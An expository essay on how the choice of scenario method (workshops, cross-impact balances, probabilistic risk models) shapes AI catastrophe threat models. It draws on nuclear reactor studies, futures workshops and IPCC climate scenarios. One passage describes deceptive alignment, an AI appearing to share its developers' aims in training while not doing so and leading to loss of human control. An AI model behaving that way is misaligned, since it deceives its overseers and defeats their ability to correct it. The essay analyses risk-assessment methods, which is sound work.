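# How much AI catastrophe threat models depend on the method used to generate them

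## Threat models, scenario methods and what it means to depend on a method

A threat model is an account of how a hazard leads step by step to harm, naming the actors, conditions and events involved. AI companies, governments and researchers write threat models for advanced AI to decide which abilities to test and which safeguards to build. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so they have no past cases to work from. They rely on judgment, which they organise with a procedure such as a workshop, a table of interacting factors or a chain of probabilities. Corporate planners and nuclear engineers built most of these procedures decades ago for their own problems. The question is how much the choice of procedure affects which dangers people guard against.

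### The basic terms

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example as an event tree, a diagram that begins with one event and branches wherever things can go either way. A developer releases a model that can devise highly convincing phishing schemes, without sufficient safeguards. The first branch is whether anyone adapts it for malicious attacks. If someone does, the next is whether existing defences detect the new method. If they don't, the last is whether the attack compromises critical national infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid, and the path from the model's release to the grid failure is a threat model.

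The meaning of "threat modelling" varies. Touzet and colleagues reserve the term for cases with an adversary who intends harm, and Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids it because some AI dangers have no clear threat actor. The wider sense, with or without an attacker, suits a comparison of methods better, because a definition that requires an attacker would exclude accidents before anyone had applied a method.

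A threat-model portfolio is the set of threat models that an organisation or a field chooses to study, measure and guard against. According to Chin, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, currently has consensus on three kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber attacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour by AI systems. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) gives criteria for choosing threats, including a credible pathway to extreme harm and a higher risk than existing tools already allow. By these criteria, the phishing example could reasonably be included in a portfolio.

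A scenario describes one possible future, usually as one of a set, and need not have a probability. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) compared more than 400 full and partial definitions and found broad agreement that scenarios are plausible stories about the future, prepared together so that each is a meaningful alternative to the others. One scenario might describe a world where defenders have the same AI models as attackers, and another a world where defenders lag behind. The phishing attack could start in both worlds but reach the power grid in only one.

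Elicitation means collecting people's judgments through a set procedure, such as a survey or a structured interview. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) describes an early procedure from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. For the phishing example, Touzet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Malcolm Murray, who showed cybersecurity experts progressively harder tasks that a language model could solve. The experts then estimated the probability that attackers with such a model would succeed at one step of an attack.

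### Four families of method

Counts of scenario methods vary. In *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) sorted them into three schools. Two years later, in *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins found eight categories with 23 variations. They made the catalogue because one technique had spread so widely that, they believed, most practitioners did not know alternatives existed.

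| Category | What people start with | What they end with |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Their own knowledge | One or more scenarios |
| Baseline | Dominant trends | A single expected future |
| Elaboration of fixed scenarios | Ready-made outlines | Detail for each outline |
| Event sequences | Branching points or possible events | Probabilities of end states, or future histories |
| Backcasting | An end state, even a fantastical one | Steps that could lead there |
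| Dimensions of uncertainty | Things that could turn out differently | Combinations of outcomes |
| Cross-impact analysis | Possible events and their influence on one another | Probabilities of events or end states |
| Modelling | A trend or a system of equations | Adjusted trends, or a range of values |

Bishop and colleagues classify 15 of the 23 variations as based on judgment and eight as based on quantification, and they add that quantification sometimes only means putting a number on an expert's opinion. Twenty of the 23 work forward from the present, which they suspect produces more conventional futures than working backward from an imagined end. That would be a fairly important effect of method, but they offer it as an impression from practice and did not test it.

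Four families of scenario methods matter most for AI. The narrative family goes back to Herman Kahn, who wrote scenarios of nuclear war at RAND, and to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack developed the technique that later became dominant. In its usual form, called intuitive logics, a workshop group picks a few important uncertainties and writes a plausible story for each combination of their outcomes. The participants draw on their knowledge of political, economic and technical forces, and typically produce four stories. Spaniol and Rowland note that this school treats plausibility as its measure of rigour. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) recount in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* that critics in business schools have called the whole practice an art.

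Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966. The Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method* traces it to the question of whether forecasters could work from perceptions of how future events may interact. It was first used in a game called Future, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away for its centenary. In the standard form, experts estimate the probability of each event, and then its probability if each of the others occurs. Repeated random draws turn these estimates into revised probabilities. A later, related method, cross-impact balances (CIB), describes the future using factors that can vary, such as the pace of AI progress. Each factor has a set of possible values, called states. Analysts score how each state of one factor promotes or hinders states of the others, then look for internally consistent combinations, in which no state undermines another. A consistent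 scenario is not necessarily likely, since several incompatible scenarios can each be consistent and at most one of them will happen.

General morphological analysis (GMA), a method named after the astronomer Fritz Zwicky, is more exhaustive. Analysts list every combination of the factors' possible states and remove those that contain an incompatible pair. Five factors with three states each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations, and checking all the pairs takes 90 judgments. The remaining combinations are the output. The standard is coverage, meaning that no combination in the table should be removed without a stated reason. Bishop and colleagues note that the familiar four-scenario matrix is a small version of this method, with two factors and two states each. They also note that the method is limited because the table omits any development that nobody currently regards as uncertain.

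Probabilistic risk models grew out of work on nuclear reactors. An American study in 1957 estimated that a hypothetical worst-case accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, but it lacked a sound method for estimating how likely such an accident was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how Norman Rasmussen of MIT led a study, published in 1975, that tried to estimate that probability. His team broke accidents into chains of component failures, gave each failure a probability and combined them. Such a model uses failure records and expert judgment to produce a probability for each level of harm. Ideally, these probabilities are calibrated, so that about one in ten of the events rated at 10 per cent occur. Nobody can check this directly for the rarest events. One American target for a single type of reactor accident was one in ten million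 a year, which Wellock notes would take generations of operating experience to confirm.

### Four reasons why two results can differ

When two teams produce different portfolios of AI threats, the difference may come from their evidence, their members, their methods or what their clients wanted. Showing that a portfolio depends on method requires a comparison in which the method varies and the other three are held constant.

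The cleanest way to test for a method effect is to give the same people the same material and brief, and change only the procedure. Any difference in the results is the method effect. But people who have spent a day on one method carry its ideas into the next, so an experimenter has to vary the order or randomly split the group between methods. A random split only works if the group is large enough to make the halves similar.

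A panel effect occurs when changing the people changes the result, even though the method, evidence and brief stay the same. It can go unnoticed when some experts decline to answer. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that some experts consulted for the 1957 reactor study refused to put a number on the chance of a disaster, because any number would lend credence to the idea that the chance could be estimated. A poll of the remaining experts includes only people who think the question can be answered.

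Researchers can isolate the effect of evidence by having the same people repeat the same exercise after learning something new, such as the results of a test of how well a model writes phishing messages. AI systems change so fast that two workshops held a year apart will differ in evidence even if their organisers didn't intend it, so this comparison is easy to confuse with the others.

Purpose is the easiest of the four to overlook. Bishop and colleagues cite Lena Börjeson and others, who sort scenarios by the question they are meant to answer: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. The same people using the same method would write different scenarios for each question. Sponsors' purposes matter too. Wellock describes how officials hoped the 1975 reactor study would "bury" the alarming report of 1957, and how one commissioner added a comparison between nuclear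 accidents and everyday risks such as car travel. That comparison became the executive summary, and the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary in 1979. The study's accident analysis fared much better, so in this case the sponsor's purpose seems to have affected the presentation more than the findings.

The reactor studies also show how hard it is to separate the causes after the fact. Before 1975, safety rules centred on a few postulated accidents, above all a large and sudden loss of cooling water. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the total risk. They put the overall chance of an accident at one in 17,000, where insiders had expected one in a million. In 1979 a small leak led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which gave the new ranking some support. Rasmussen had a new method, but he also had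 far more operating data than his predecessors, better computers and a staff of nearly 60. The manufacturer General Electric had also argued in the 1960s that the official list of accidents overlooked small mishaps. The history therefore can't show how much of the change in ranking the method caused.

Wright and colleagues make a related complaint that the evidence for scenario planning methods often consists of anecdotes about times they went well. A satisfied client is evidence that some combination of people, material and procedure worked, but not of which of these was responsible.

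### What a method can change

A method can affect which threats get onto the list. Chin used two criteria to choose six catastrophic risks. Three of them (weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and a sudden loss of control over AI) were included because leading companies already test for the relevant capabilities. That criterion alone would have left out the other three (a gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict), which were included partly because they fill different positions on a grid of seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional and whether it follows a straight causal path. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses another rule for its cyber attack models: where historical data exist, they should show that the scenario has been prevalent. This favours attacks that have happened before, but a further rule counteracts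 this by saying that the set should reflect the ways in which language models help attackers, including novel risks.

Two analysts can also agree that a threat belongs on the list and still describe it differently. Take deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' aims during training but does not. Touzet and colleagues analyse it with two engineering techniques. In failure mode and effect analysis, it is a fault in one component, the training process, which rewards answers that fool human reviewers. In a bow-tie diagram, it is one of several causes of a central event, the loss of human control over a powerful AI agent, and the diagram also shows the consequences of that event and barriers such as an internationally coordinated shutdown. An engineer with only the first description would look for a way to fix the training, while the second also includes action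 that governments could take.

The ranking of threats can also change, as it did for the reactors, even when the list and the descriptions stay the same. If one group ranks threats by the worst conceivable outcome and another by probability multiplied by harm, an unlikely catastrophe may come first for one and far down for the other. Changes in the list, the descriptions and the ranking need separate measures, because two methods could produce nearly identical lists but opposite priorities, and someone who compared only the lists would conclude that method hardly matters.

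### When dependence on method is an error

Dependence on method is not a mistake in itself, since people use different methods to answer different questions. In the mid-1960s the American nuclear authorities obtained two estimates of the chance of a major reactor accident. The first, based on the short operating record, was no more than one in 500 per reactor-year. For the second, analysts combined judgment, failure data and diagrams of the safety systems, and arrived at between one in a hundred million and one in ten thousand trillion per reactor-year. The estimates differ by a factor of at least 200,000, but they do not strictly contradict each other, because the first is only an upper bound on the value that the second tries to estimate. A short record can support little more than an upper bound.

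The second estimate was also flawed. Bartel reports that officials traced its large error to the difficulty of accounting for failures with a common cause. Suppose two pumps each fail once in a thousand demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a maintenance mistake made on both, they fail together about once in ten thousand demands, a hundred times as often. An analyst who multiplies the two probabilities out of habit gets a result that depends on method in the bad sense, because it rests on an assumption of independence that nobody who knew the plant would defend. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

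More often, the calculation is correct but readers misinterpret the result. A planning team may write a vivid story to stretch its managers' imagination, and a year later someone quotes it as a forecast. Analysts may find that a combination of states is self-consistent, and a reader assumes it is probable. The most serious misreading concerns dangers missing from a portfolio. A danger can be absent because people examined it and judged it remote, or because their procedure could not have included it, and the finished list does not show which.

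A common remedy is to use more than one method. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from other industries, each with its own function, and advises AI companies against relying on any single one. A second method can expose gaps in the first, but it cannot show which ranking is right when the two conflict. If the same few experts supply the judgments for both methods, agreement between the results may only mean that those experts were consistent.

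## Four workshop methods applied to the same material

In 2009 two professional futurists, Andrew Curry and Wendy Schultz, tested whether different scenario methods lead to different scenarios by applying four methods to the research from a finished project. They published the results in the *Journal of Futures Studies* as *Roads Less Travelled*, and later shortened the article for Inayatullah and Milojević's collection *CLA 2.0* (2015).

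The original project, for the Carnegie UK Trust, looked at civil society (charities, clubs, campaigns and other groups outside government and business) in Britain and Ireland up to 2025. Its researchers had interviewed people in the field and listed "drivers of change", the trends and forces that might shape civil society. Curry and Schultz, who had both worked on the project, ran two workshops at Curry's consultancy, The Futures Company, with colleagues and some outside guests. They tried two methods in each workshop.

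### The methods and their scenarios

The 2x2 matrix produced four worlds. One axis ran from top-down to bottom-up relations between people and institutions, and the other from "my identity" to "our identity". In the first world, a fragile state marginalises minorities and tolerates civil society only where it serves national goals. In the second, companies encourage volunteering to attract recruits, and people negotiate everything slowly. The third has a weak centre and a coffee-house culture in which civil society connects ethnic and cultural groups. In the fourth, the state negotiates a strong national identity with those groups, and people left out of that identity can turn to violence.

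Causal layered analysis (CLA), which Sohail Inayatullah set out in *Causal Layered Analysis* (1998), divides an issue into four layers: what people commonly say about it (the litany), its social causes, the worldview behind them, and the myths or metaphors underneath. A group works down through the layers, changes the worldview or metaphor, and then works back up to a new scenario. One of the workshop's litanies was that civil society protects people against powerful interests. Laws on free speech and assembly supported this, and the worldview underneath came from the European Enlightenment. The group then asked how the issue would look from a Confucian or Buddhist worldview, which led them to Chinese mandarins and to senior British civil servants, who are also called mandarins. In the finished scenario, a mandarin class listens only to organisations that have earned a hearing through the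 quality of their work. In one of the other two CLA scenarios, a global civil society acts as guardian of future generations, and in the other, people rebuild local communities with digital tools.

Schultz developed the Manoa method in Hawaii to produce futures as unlike the present as possible. Participants choose three to five emerging issues, trace the consequences of each, then look for ways the consequences affect one another. Two further steps add cultural detail and a title. The workshop group chose new forms of spirituality, the surveillance state and long, healthy lives. They reasoned that people who lived longer, healthier lives would not retire, so younger workers would wait longer for promotion and grow resentful. Surveillance would make communities safer but provoke a backlash, and living "off the grid" would become far more valuable. The spiritual revival would moderate the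 public argument about surveillance.

Scenario archetypes are ready-made outlines that participants fill in. Researchers in Hawaii derived them by sorting forecasts available in the 1970s into six families: continued growth, a disciplined society, environmental sustainability, high-technology transformation, spiritual transcendence and collapse. The workshop participants worked in pairs to fit drivers and interview quotations into the outlines. In the disciplined society, for example, the authorities license most civil society organisations, and in the high-technology future, people organise around issues more than places.

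| Method | Scenarios | Scale | Judgments of the results | Mood in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x2 matrix | Four | National | Coherent and useful, but not startling | Like solving a puzzle, sometimes a slog |
| CLA | Three | One global, one national, one local | Reached deep cultural assumptions | Funny at first, then slower and more thoughtful |
| Manoa | One, unfinished | Several at once | Vivid and far from the present, with limited depth | Playful, then flagging |
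| Archetypes | Five | National | Distinct, with little on how each future came about | Useful talk about where each driver belonged |

The methods themselves plausibly explain why the 2x2 and CLA scenarios differ in scale. Every scenario in a matrix is defined by the same two axes, so if the axes describe a country, all four scenarios will too. The CLA group built each scenario from a separate theme and could move from global problems to local ones. Curry and Schultz also found that CLA's question about who is privileged and who is silenced led to greater clarity than the matrix discussion of winners and losers.

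The choice of method can affect whether a subject appears in a set of scenarios. The published summaries of the four matrix worlds don't mention the natural environment, whereas one of the five archetype scenarios is entirely about sustainability, with civil society helping to frame the debate on climate change. That archetype's outline was written decades earlier, so the participants did not have to find the subject in the Carnegie material, and an archetype exercise on almost any topic would have included it.

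### How much the comparison can show

Curry and Schultz conclude that the methods produced very different stories, answering their question with an "unequivocal 'yes'." That is too strong for what they call a pilot project and a practitioner's exploration. Some of the content also overlaps: a state that keeps civil society under control appears both in the matrix and among the archetypes, and the surveillance state appears in the Manoa scenario, so a planner worried about repression would have found relevant material in all three.

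A bigger difficulty is that two groups using the same method on the same material would also write different scenarios. Measuring the effect of the method requires knowing how large that variation is, and the four trials included no repeat. The Carnegie project's organisers had already used CLA in large workshops. Scottish Community Alliance's *Futures for Civil Society* (2009) reports that the inquiry developed four scenarios; the smaller CLA exercise produced three. A close comparison of the two CLA sets would have given a rough idea of the variation, but Curry and Schultz reasonably set the earlier scenarios aside to keep their trials comparable.

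Some differences in the results may come from the people involved rather than the methods. Two colleagues who had not worked on the Carnegie project drafted the axes for the matrix, and the workshop group then refined them. Nearly everything in a 2x2 exercise depends on the axes, so these two people had much more influence over this method than over the others. Their identity axis was almost the same as one that The Futures Company had recently used in work for a development charity. A different firm might have chosen different axes and produced four quite different worlds. The workshop participants may also have differed between methods. Some compared CLA with both the matrix and Manoa, which suggests that they attended both days, but it is unclear from the 2015 account whether the two groups were identical.

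The order of the exercises also matters. The group did the Manoa exercise straight after the matrix, so they were already familiar with the subject and may have welcomed a change. Their energy fell later, and Curry and Schultz could not tell whether this was because the task was difficult or because it was late.

The material and the brief also varied a little. For three of the methods, participants started from drivers the project had already identified as significant. For Manoa, the organisers went back to the longer list and picked the three drivers that seemed newest. This could count as part of the method, since Manoa calls for emerging issues, but it means much of the scenario's strangeness was already in the drivers. Manoa is also meant for futures at least 25 years away, while the Carnegie question stopped at 2025. If participants had the longer horizon in mind, their scenario would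 have departed further from the present under any method.

No outsiders scored the scenarios blind to the method used. The authors relied on participants' comments and their own judgment, including their sense of the energy in the room, and one of them had invented one of the methods. I think their observations still have some value, and they are frank about Manoa's problems, but an inventor's hopes could affect ratings such as "vivid" and "deep". The finding about scale is safer because readers can check it against the scenarios.

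Lack of time harmed the results more than the paper acknowledges. The paper states that the speed of the process does not appear to have materially affected the outcomes, but also that this speed handicapped the Manoa results. The group finished three of Manoa's five steps and wrote one scenario, so nobody could see how much a full set of scenarios would have varied.

Time pressure also led the participants to skip the collapse archetype, the one closest to catastrophe. A reader of the five finished scenarios might wrongly assume that they had considered a breakdown of society and found it implausible. Other versions of the technique include collapse. The arts group FoAM summarises the four futures in Dator's *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (2009) as continuation, collapse, discipline and transformation, and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) also has collapse among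 its four archetypes. An organiser who follows either list has to ask somebody to write a disaster, whereas a 2x2 group has to write one only if disaster lies at the end of one of its axes. No experiment is needed to demonstrate this effect of the method, but the inclusion of collapse in a list is not evidence of how likely it is.

Curry and Schultz concluded that practitioners should combine methods, for instance by using CLA questions to enrich a matrix. Schultz later criticised the matrix more sharply. In *Scenarios* (2012), Schultz, Crews and Lum object that it is meant to produce four unique futures from only two main uncertainties. Combining methods may well improve a project, but it also makes a result harder to trace to any one method.

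### Other comparisons

Few later studies hold the people or the material fixed while changing the method. In *Improving scenario methodology*, Wright, Meadows and colleagues (2017) included empirical comparisons of scenario methods among the research they wanted to see. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research on scenario planning and reported a shortage of studies on its influence, which left little guidance on how to make scenarios work better.

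Some controlled experiments exist, but they mostly test how scenarios affect the people who use them. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Krantz, Kunreuther and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using either a scenario version or a forecast version of the same decision tool. Both groups explored the options in similar ways but chose differently, and those with the scenario version chose strategies that performed well across the full range of uncertainties. The change in presentation affected people's priorities, but the experiment does not show whether two workshop methods would produce different options.

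*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops in which 54 participants brainstormed about the risks of either a chatbot companion or an AI system for allocating donated kidneys. The workshops used two structured methods, with a blank canvas as a control. In a Futures Wheel, a team puts an AI use at the centre and works outward through three rings of consequences, much as the Manoa group did with its emerging issues. In Empathy Mapping, the team picks a person affected by the system and describes what that person sees, hears, thinks and feels.

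These two procedures probably bring up different risks. A team tracing consequences might get from chatbot companions to a decline in marriage, while a team imagining one lonely user might think first of dependence or humiliation. But Govers and colleagues compared teams with and without AI assistance, so their results don't show which dangers a Futures Wheel would find that Empathy Mapping would miss. Assistance improved the quality of the assessments and the participants' experience for the chatbot, but improved quality little for the kidney system. A full comparison would need to cover three methods, two AI systems and the presence or absence of help, which makes twelve combinations, a lot for 54 participants.

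### Disorder in scenario methods

People keep inventing and classifying methods despite the shortage of comparisons. *The Scenario Planning Paradox* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) traces a complaint that scholars have repeated since 2001, when Antonio Martelli wrote that scenario work suffered from "methodological chaos". Scholars who repeat it often propose a new classification to restore order. The paper lists more than 20 such works, including Bishop and colleagues' catalogue, and argues that their growing number has added to the disorder. Curry and Schultz say that the catalogue wrongly treats Manoa as a way of extending current trends.

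Martelli also objected that the results of intuitive logics are closely tied to the particular experts who take part, and that outsiders can hardly check whether the approach was valid because clients keep most of the studies private. As a result, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the panel.

Spaniol and Rowland suggest two responses to this variety and do not choose between them. Scholars could treat it as an asset and stop apologising for it, or they could stop adding theories and classifications and test the ones they have. They mention a few experiments as rare exceptions, including Paul Schoemaker's 1993 work with business students on overconfidence and on the tendency to think a detailed combination of events more likely than one of its parts. The first response may suit a consultant who wants many methods to choose from, but it is little help to someone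 who has to decide whether a danger is missing because of the method used.

Spaniol and Rowland themselves took a more positive view of the field in *Defining scenario*, concluding that scholars are less confused about the word's meaning than they claim. Hines (2026), in *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight*, sees practitioners converging on the basic steps of a project, with a "healthy divergence" in how they carry them out. These views do more to rebut the charge that the field is chaotic than to settle whether the method affects the results, because people can agree that every project needs a step for building scenarios and still get different futures from different ways of doing it.

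The most substantial evidence of convergence comes from *Scenario Archetypes*, in which Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues collected more than 450 seemingly disparate scenarios from 1997 to 2011 and sorted over 160 of them into three types of world, including business as usual and barbarisation. If so many projects produce the same few types, the choice of method may matter less than the workshop results suggest. But the types are broad, and they existed before the sorting began. A coffee-house culture and a country where companies promote volunteering might both count as business as usual, though a charity would prepare for them differently.

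## Climate scenarios rechecked with cross-impact balances

Climate research allows a cleaner comparison than the civil society workshops because researchers later applied a different method to one team's published scenarios. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 greenhouse gas emissions scenarios in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). The report's writing team had used intuitive logics to develop the underlying stories. In 2012 two researchers rechecked those stories with cross-impact balances (CIB) and concluded that the SRES set underrepresented one kind of high-emission world.

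### How CIB works

*Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) justifies the method by the number of influences and combinations that scenarios involve. Ten factors can influence one another in 90 ways, and if each has three states, they can combine in 59,049 ways. Psychological experiments suggest that people can reliably handle about seven interacting items at once, and later research put the limit lower. A group that builds scenarios by discussion will therefore miss some influences and nearly all the combinations. Weimer-Jehle, a physicist, devised CIB in 2001 for a German study of electricity markets, as a middle way between discussion and mathematical simulation.

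Analysts begin by choosing the factors, typically 10 to 20, and giving each two to four states. For every pair of states from different factors, they ask experts whether one makes the other more or less likely, and whether any effect is slight, moderate or strong. For example, they might ask whether high education levels, with nothing else known, make high incomes more or less likely. The answers become scores from -3 (strongly hinders) through 0 (no effect) to +3 (strongly promotes). Experts should score only direct influences, because the calculation accounts for indirect ones later and including them here would count them twice.

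This example uses three factors: world population, income per person and education. High education tends to raise incomes, and high education and high incomes both tend to keep population low. High incomes also help to keep education high, and a low population raises incomes slightly. The scores below are illustrative, and each factor has only two states.

| Influence of | on high income | on high education | on low population |
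|---|---|---|---|
| High income | | +2 | +1 |
| High education | +2 | | +2 |
| Low population | +1 | 0 | |

Opposite states have opposite effects, so low education scores -2 for high income and +2 for low income.

To test a scenario, analysts calculate a total for every state of each factor. If *C*(*a*, *b*) is the score for the influence of state *a* on state *b*, the total for *b* is the sum of *C*(*a*, *b*) over the states *a* that the scenario assigns to all the other factors. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) gives the formal rule that a scenario is consistent if the state it assigns to each factor has the highest total for that factor, with ties allowed.

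In a scenario with high education, high income and low population, high income scores +3 (+2 from education and +1 from population), while low income scores -3. High education scores +2 against -2 for low education, and low population scores +3 against -3 for high population. Each state has net support from the others, so the scenario is self-consistent.

If education changes to low and the rest stays the same, high income receives -2 from education and +1 from population, for a total of -1, while low income totals +1. Low population also totals -1 against +1 for high population. Low education totals -2 against +2 for high education, because high incomes promote schooling. Analysts use the largest shortfall, here 4, as the scenario's inconsistency score. Only two of the eight possible combinations in this example pass: high education with high income and low population, and low education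 with low income and high population.

An analyst can try to repair a failed scenario by moving each factor to its best-supported state. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) warns that these changes often create new inconsistencies elsewhere, although a few rounds may lead to a consistent scenario. In the example, correcting all three factors at once produces a scenario with high education, low income and high population, and a second round of corrections restores the original scenario. Correcting only education makes the scenario consistent immediately.

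CIB requires twice as many expert judgments as the pairwise compatibility check in general morphological analysis (GMA), because the effect of education on income differs from the effect of income on education. CIB is also stricter. If two states can coexist but the rest of the scenario favours something else, GMA would keep the combination and CIB would reject it. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* gives an example about people's opinions, with five factors of three states each, in which only two of the 243 combinations are consistent. Tom's and Ray's opinions are correlated in the consistent scenarios even though neither directly influences the other. A discussion group could easily miss such an indirect link.

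### The IPCC's storylines

The SRES team organised its four storylines around two contrasts, between economic and environmental priorities and between a global and a regional outlook. In the IPCC's description, the A1 family divides into worlds that rely on fossil fuels, on other energy sources or on a balance of the two. In A2, regions are self-reliant, population keeps growing and technology advances more slowly. B1 is a convergent world with an emphasis on sustainability, and in B2 the emphasis is on local solutions. According to the IPCC, the A1 scenarios alone span every category of cumulative emissions, so a storyline did not determine how much carbon people would emit.

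The team tried to keep the scenarios consistent. Modellers could not freely combine population and income figures, because the scenarios had to respect known relationships between such factors. But the writers made the final judgment. Two of the four storylines used the same population projection, and the IPCC explained that this only indicated that the writing team judged it consistent with both. Numerical models offered a further check, but only on the parts of a story they represented, so an impossible energy supply was easier to detect than an unlikely form of government.

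Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, scored the SRES storylines with CIB and found that the four main ones varied widely in internal consistency. They also generated and ranked a very large number of alternative combinations. Many fully consistent scenarios were missing from the SRES. It included some scenarios with highly carbon-intensive development, meaning high carbon dioxide emissions per unit of energy used, but they found that it had too few.

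This comes closer to isolating the effect of the method than the workshops did. Schweizer and Kriegler based their scores on the SRES's own assumptions about how the factors affect one another, not on a rival theory of economic growth. If those assumptions support more carbon-heavy worlds than the SRES writers included, the writers' procedure is a plausible reason for the omission.

Still, the recheck changed the people as well as the procedure. According to Weimer-Jehle, checking an existing set of scenarios involves reconstructing its factors and preparing a new matrix of scores. Someone has to decide whether to score a sentence about technology spreading slowly as -1 or -2, and the original writers might have chosen differently. Schweizer and Kriegler also had twelve more years of hindsight, which could have affected how they read an ambiguous passage.

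Governments also influenced the published set. Without their final plenary meeting, the IPCC would have recommended only the four main scenarios as a minimum set for other researchers, instead of six. The additions included a fossil-intensive scenario, so the meeting made high emissions more prominent. But the IPCC also merged the writers' separate A1 versions for coal and for oil and gas into one fossil-intensive group. Researchers who used only the recommended scenarios were therefore using a selection shaped by politics, which a better scenario method would not have prevented.

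### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

Schweizer and another colleague then used CIB while climate researchers were still preparing the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, the successors to the SRES. These pathways sort futures by how hard it would be to cut emissions (the challenge to mitigation) and how hard it would be to cope with a changed climate (the challenge to adaptation). In three of the five types, the two challenges are both low, both medium or both high. In the fourth, adaptation is the main difficulty, and in the fifth, it is mitigation.

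The researchers first asked 74 experts which factors mattered most, and 25 replied in time. A factor normally needed votes from a quarter of the respondents. Educational attainment got votes from only six (24 per cent), but the researchers included it because participants at an earlier workshop had discussed it at length. The final list had 13 factors, including population, income, extreme poverty, quality of governance and carbon intensity. A factor left off this list could not appear in any scenario, however carefully the researchers carried out the later stages.

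Each of the 13 factors had a low, medium and high trend, giving 1,594,323 combinations. The full matrix required 1,404 judgments. The researchers divided these among 19 experts by field, and each expert supplied between 108 and 216. They gave everyone standard definitions and, where possible, numerical projections. Experts at the workshops made 108 judgments in an hour or less, spending about half a minute on each.

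Software then ranked every combination by consistency, and the researchers kept the top 1,000, roughly one in 1,600. These had inconsistency scores from 0 to 9, and only a score of 0 means full consistency, so some would have failed the strict test. The cut-off reflects how many combinations the researchers wanted to study.

In 850 of the 1,000 scenarios, the two kinds of challenge were both low, both medium or both high, and most of these were medium or high. The other 150 were mixed. Governance mattered a great deal. Where it was poor, agriculture, education and incomes suffered, and societies became less able to adapt. One mixed type combined poor governance with rapid innovation. In that world, people develop clean energy but make little progress against poverty, so emissions become easier to control while much of the population remains vulnerable.

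Many factors had scores from more than one expert, so the researchers could split the judgments into two panels and run the analysis twice. They also varied some of their own later choices.

| What they changed | What they kept | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| The expert panel | Factors, questions and calculation | Agreement on governance, disagreement on innovation |
| The weights given to factors | Expert scores | More worlds with mixed challenges |
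| Whether coastal population counted as a challenge | Expert scores | Counting it gave fewer worlds with low adaptation challenges and more with both challenges high |

The disagreement over innovation is a panel effect. With the first panel's scores, innovation mainly made emissions easier to cut, although earlier research had treated it as important for adaptation. The second panel's scores led to a different finding. The other two rows show method effects, since the same experts' scores led to different classifications when the analysts changed the procedure. These effects arose after the consistency check, when the analysts turned each combination into two numbers and set the boundaries between types.

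One of those decisions, counting agricultural productivity towards both challenges, may have inflated the figure of 850. Low productivity raises both scores and high productivity lowers both, which pushes combinations towards matching challenges even before any social mechanism has an effect. Counting it twice was reasonable, because farming affects both emissions and people's ability to cope with drought. But 850 is not a measure of how closely the two challenges are linked in the world.

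The panels' agreement on governance is more reassuring, but it has limits. Both panels used the same 13 factors and definitions, and where only one expert had scored an influence, they presumably shared that expert's answer too. Two wholly separate panels might have disagreed more. The same experts also didn't spend a day using intuitive logics, so the study can't show how much CIB changed the result compared with an ordinary workshop.

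### Is CIB more objective?

Lloyd and Schweizer (2014), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, argue that climate science depends awkwardly on intuition. Climate models need emissions as an input, the emissions come from scenarios, and the logic of the scenarios has traditionally come from very subjective methods. They distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and judge cross-impact balances more objective than the traditional approach, partly because outsiders can inspect the scores and the calculation does not depend on what the analyst hopes to find. They consider the objection that not all seven meanings suit scenario work, but conclude that climate assessments should meet them all, because the climate is real and exists independently of the people studying it.

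That last step is less convincing for emissions than for the climate. Emissions depend on what people decide, and some of them decide after reading scenarios. But the case for open scores doesn't need such a strong premise. When the two panels disagreed about innovation, the researchers could trace the result to particular judgments. Curry and Schultz had no comparable way to learn why their 2x2 group had left the natural environment out of its summaries.

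Weimer-Jehle reports Schweizer's comparison of CIB with the work of the psychologist Paul Meehl, who asked in 1954 whether experts or formal rules better predict how a patient or an offender will fare. The evidence favoured the rules. Scenario building also requires combining many pieces of information, which a computer can do without getting tired. But psychologists could check each prediction against what the patient later did and correct the rules. Nobody can do that for a scenario of 2100, so Meehl's results support using a fixed procedure to combine judgments but do not show that CIB's procedure is accurate.

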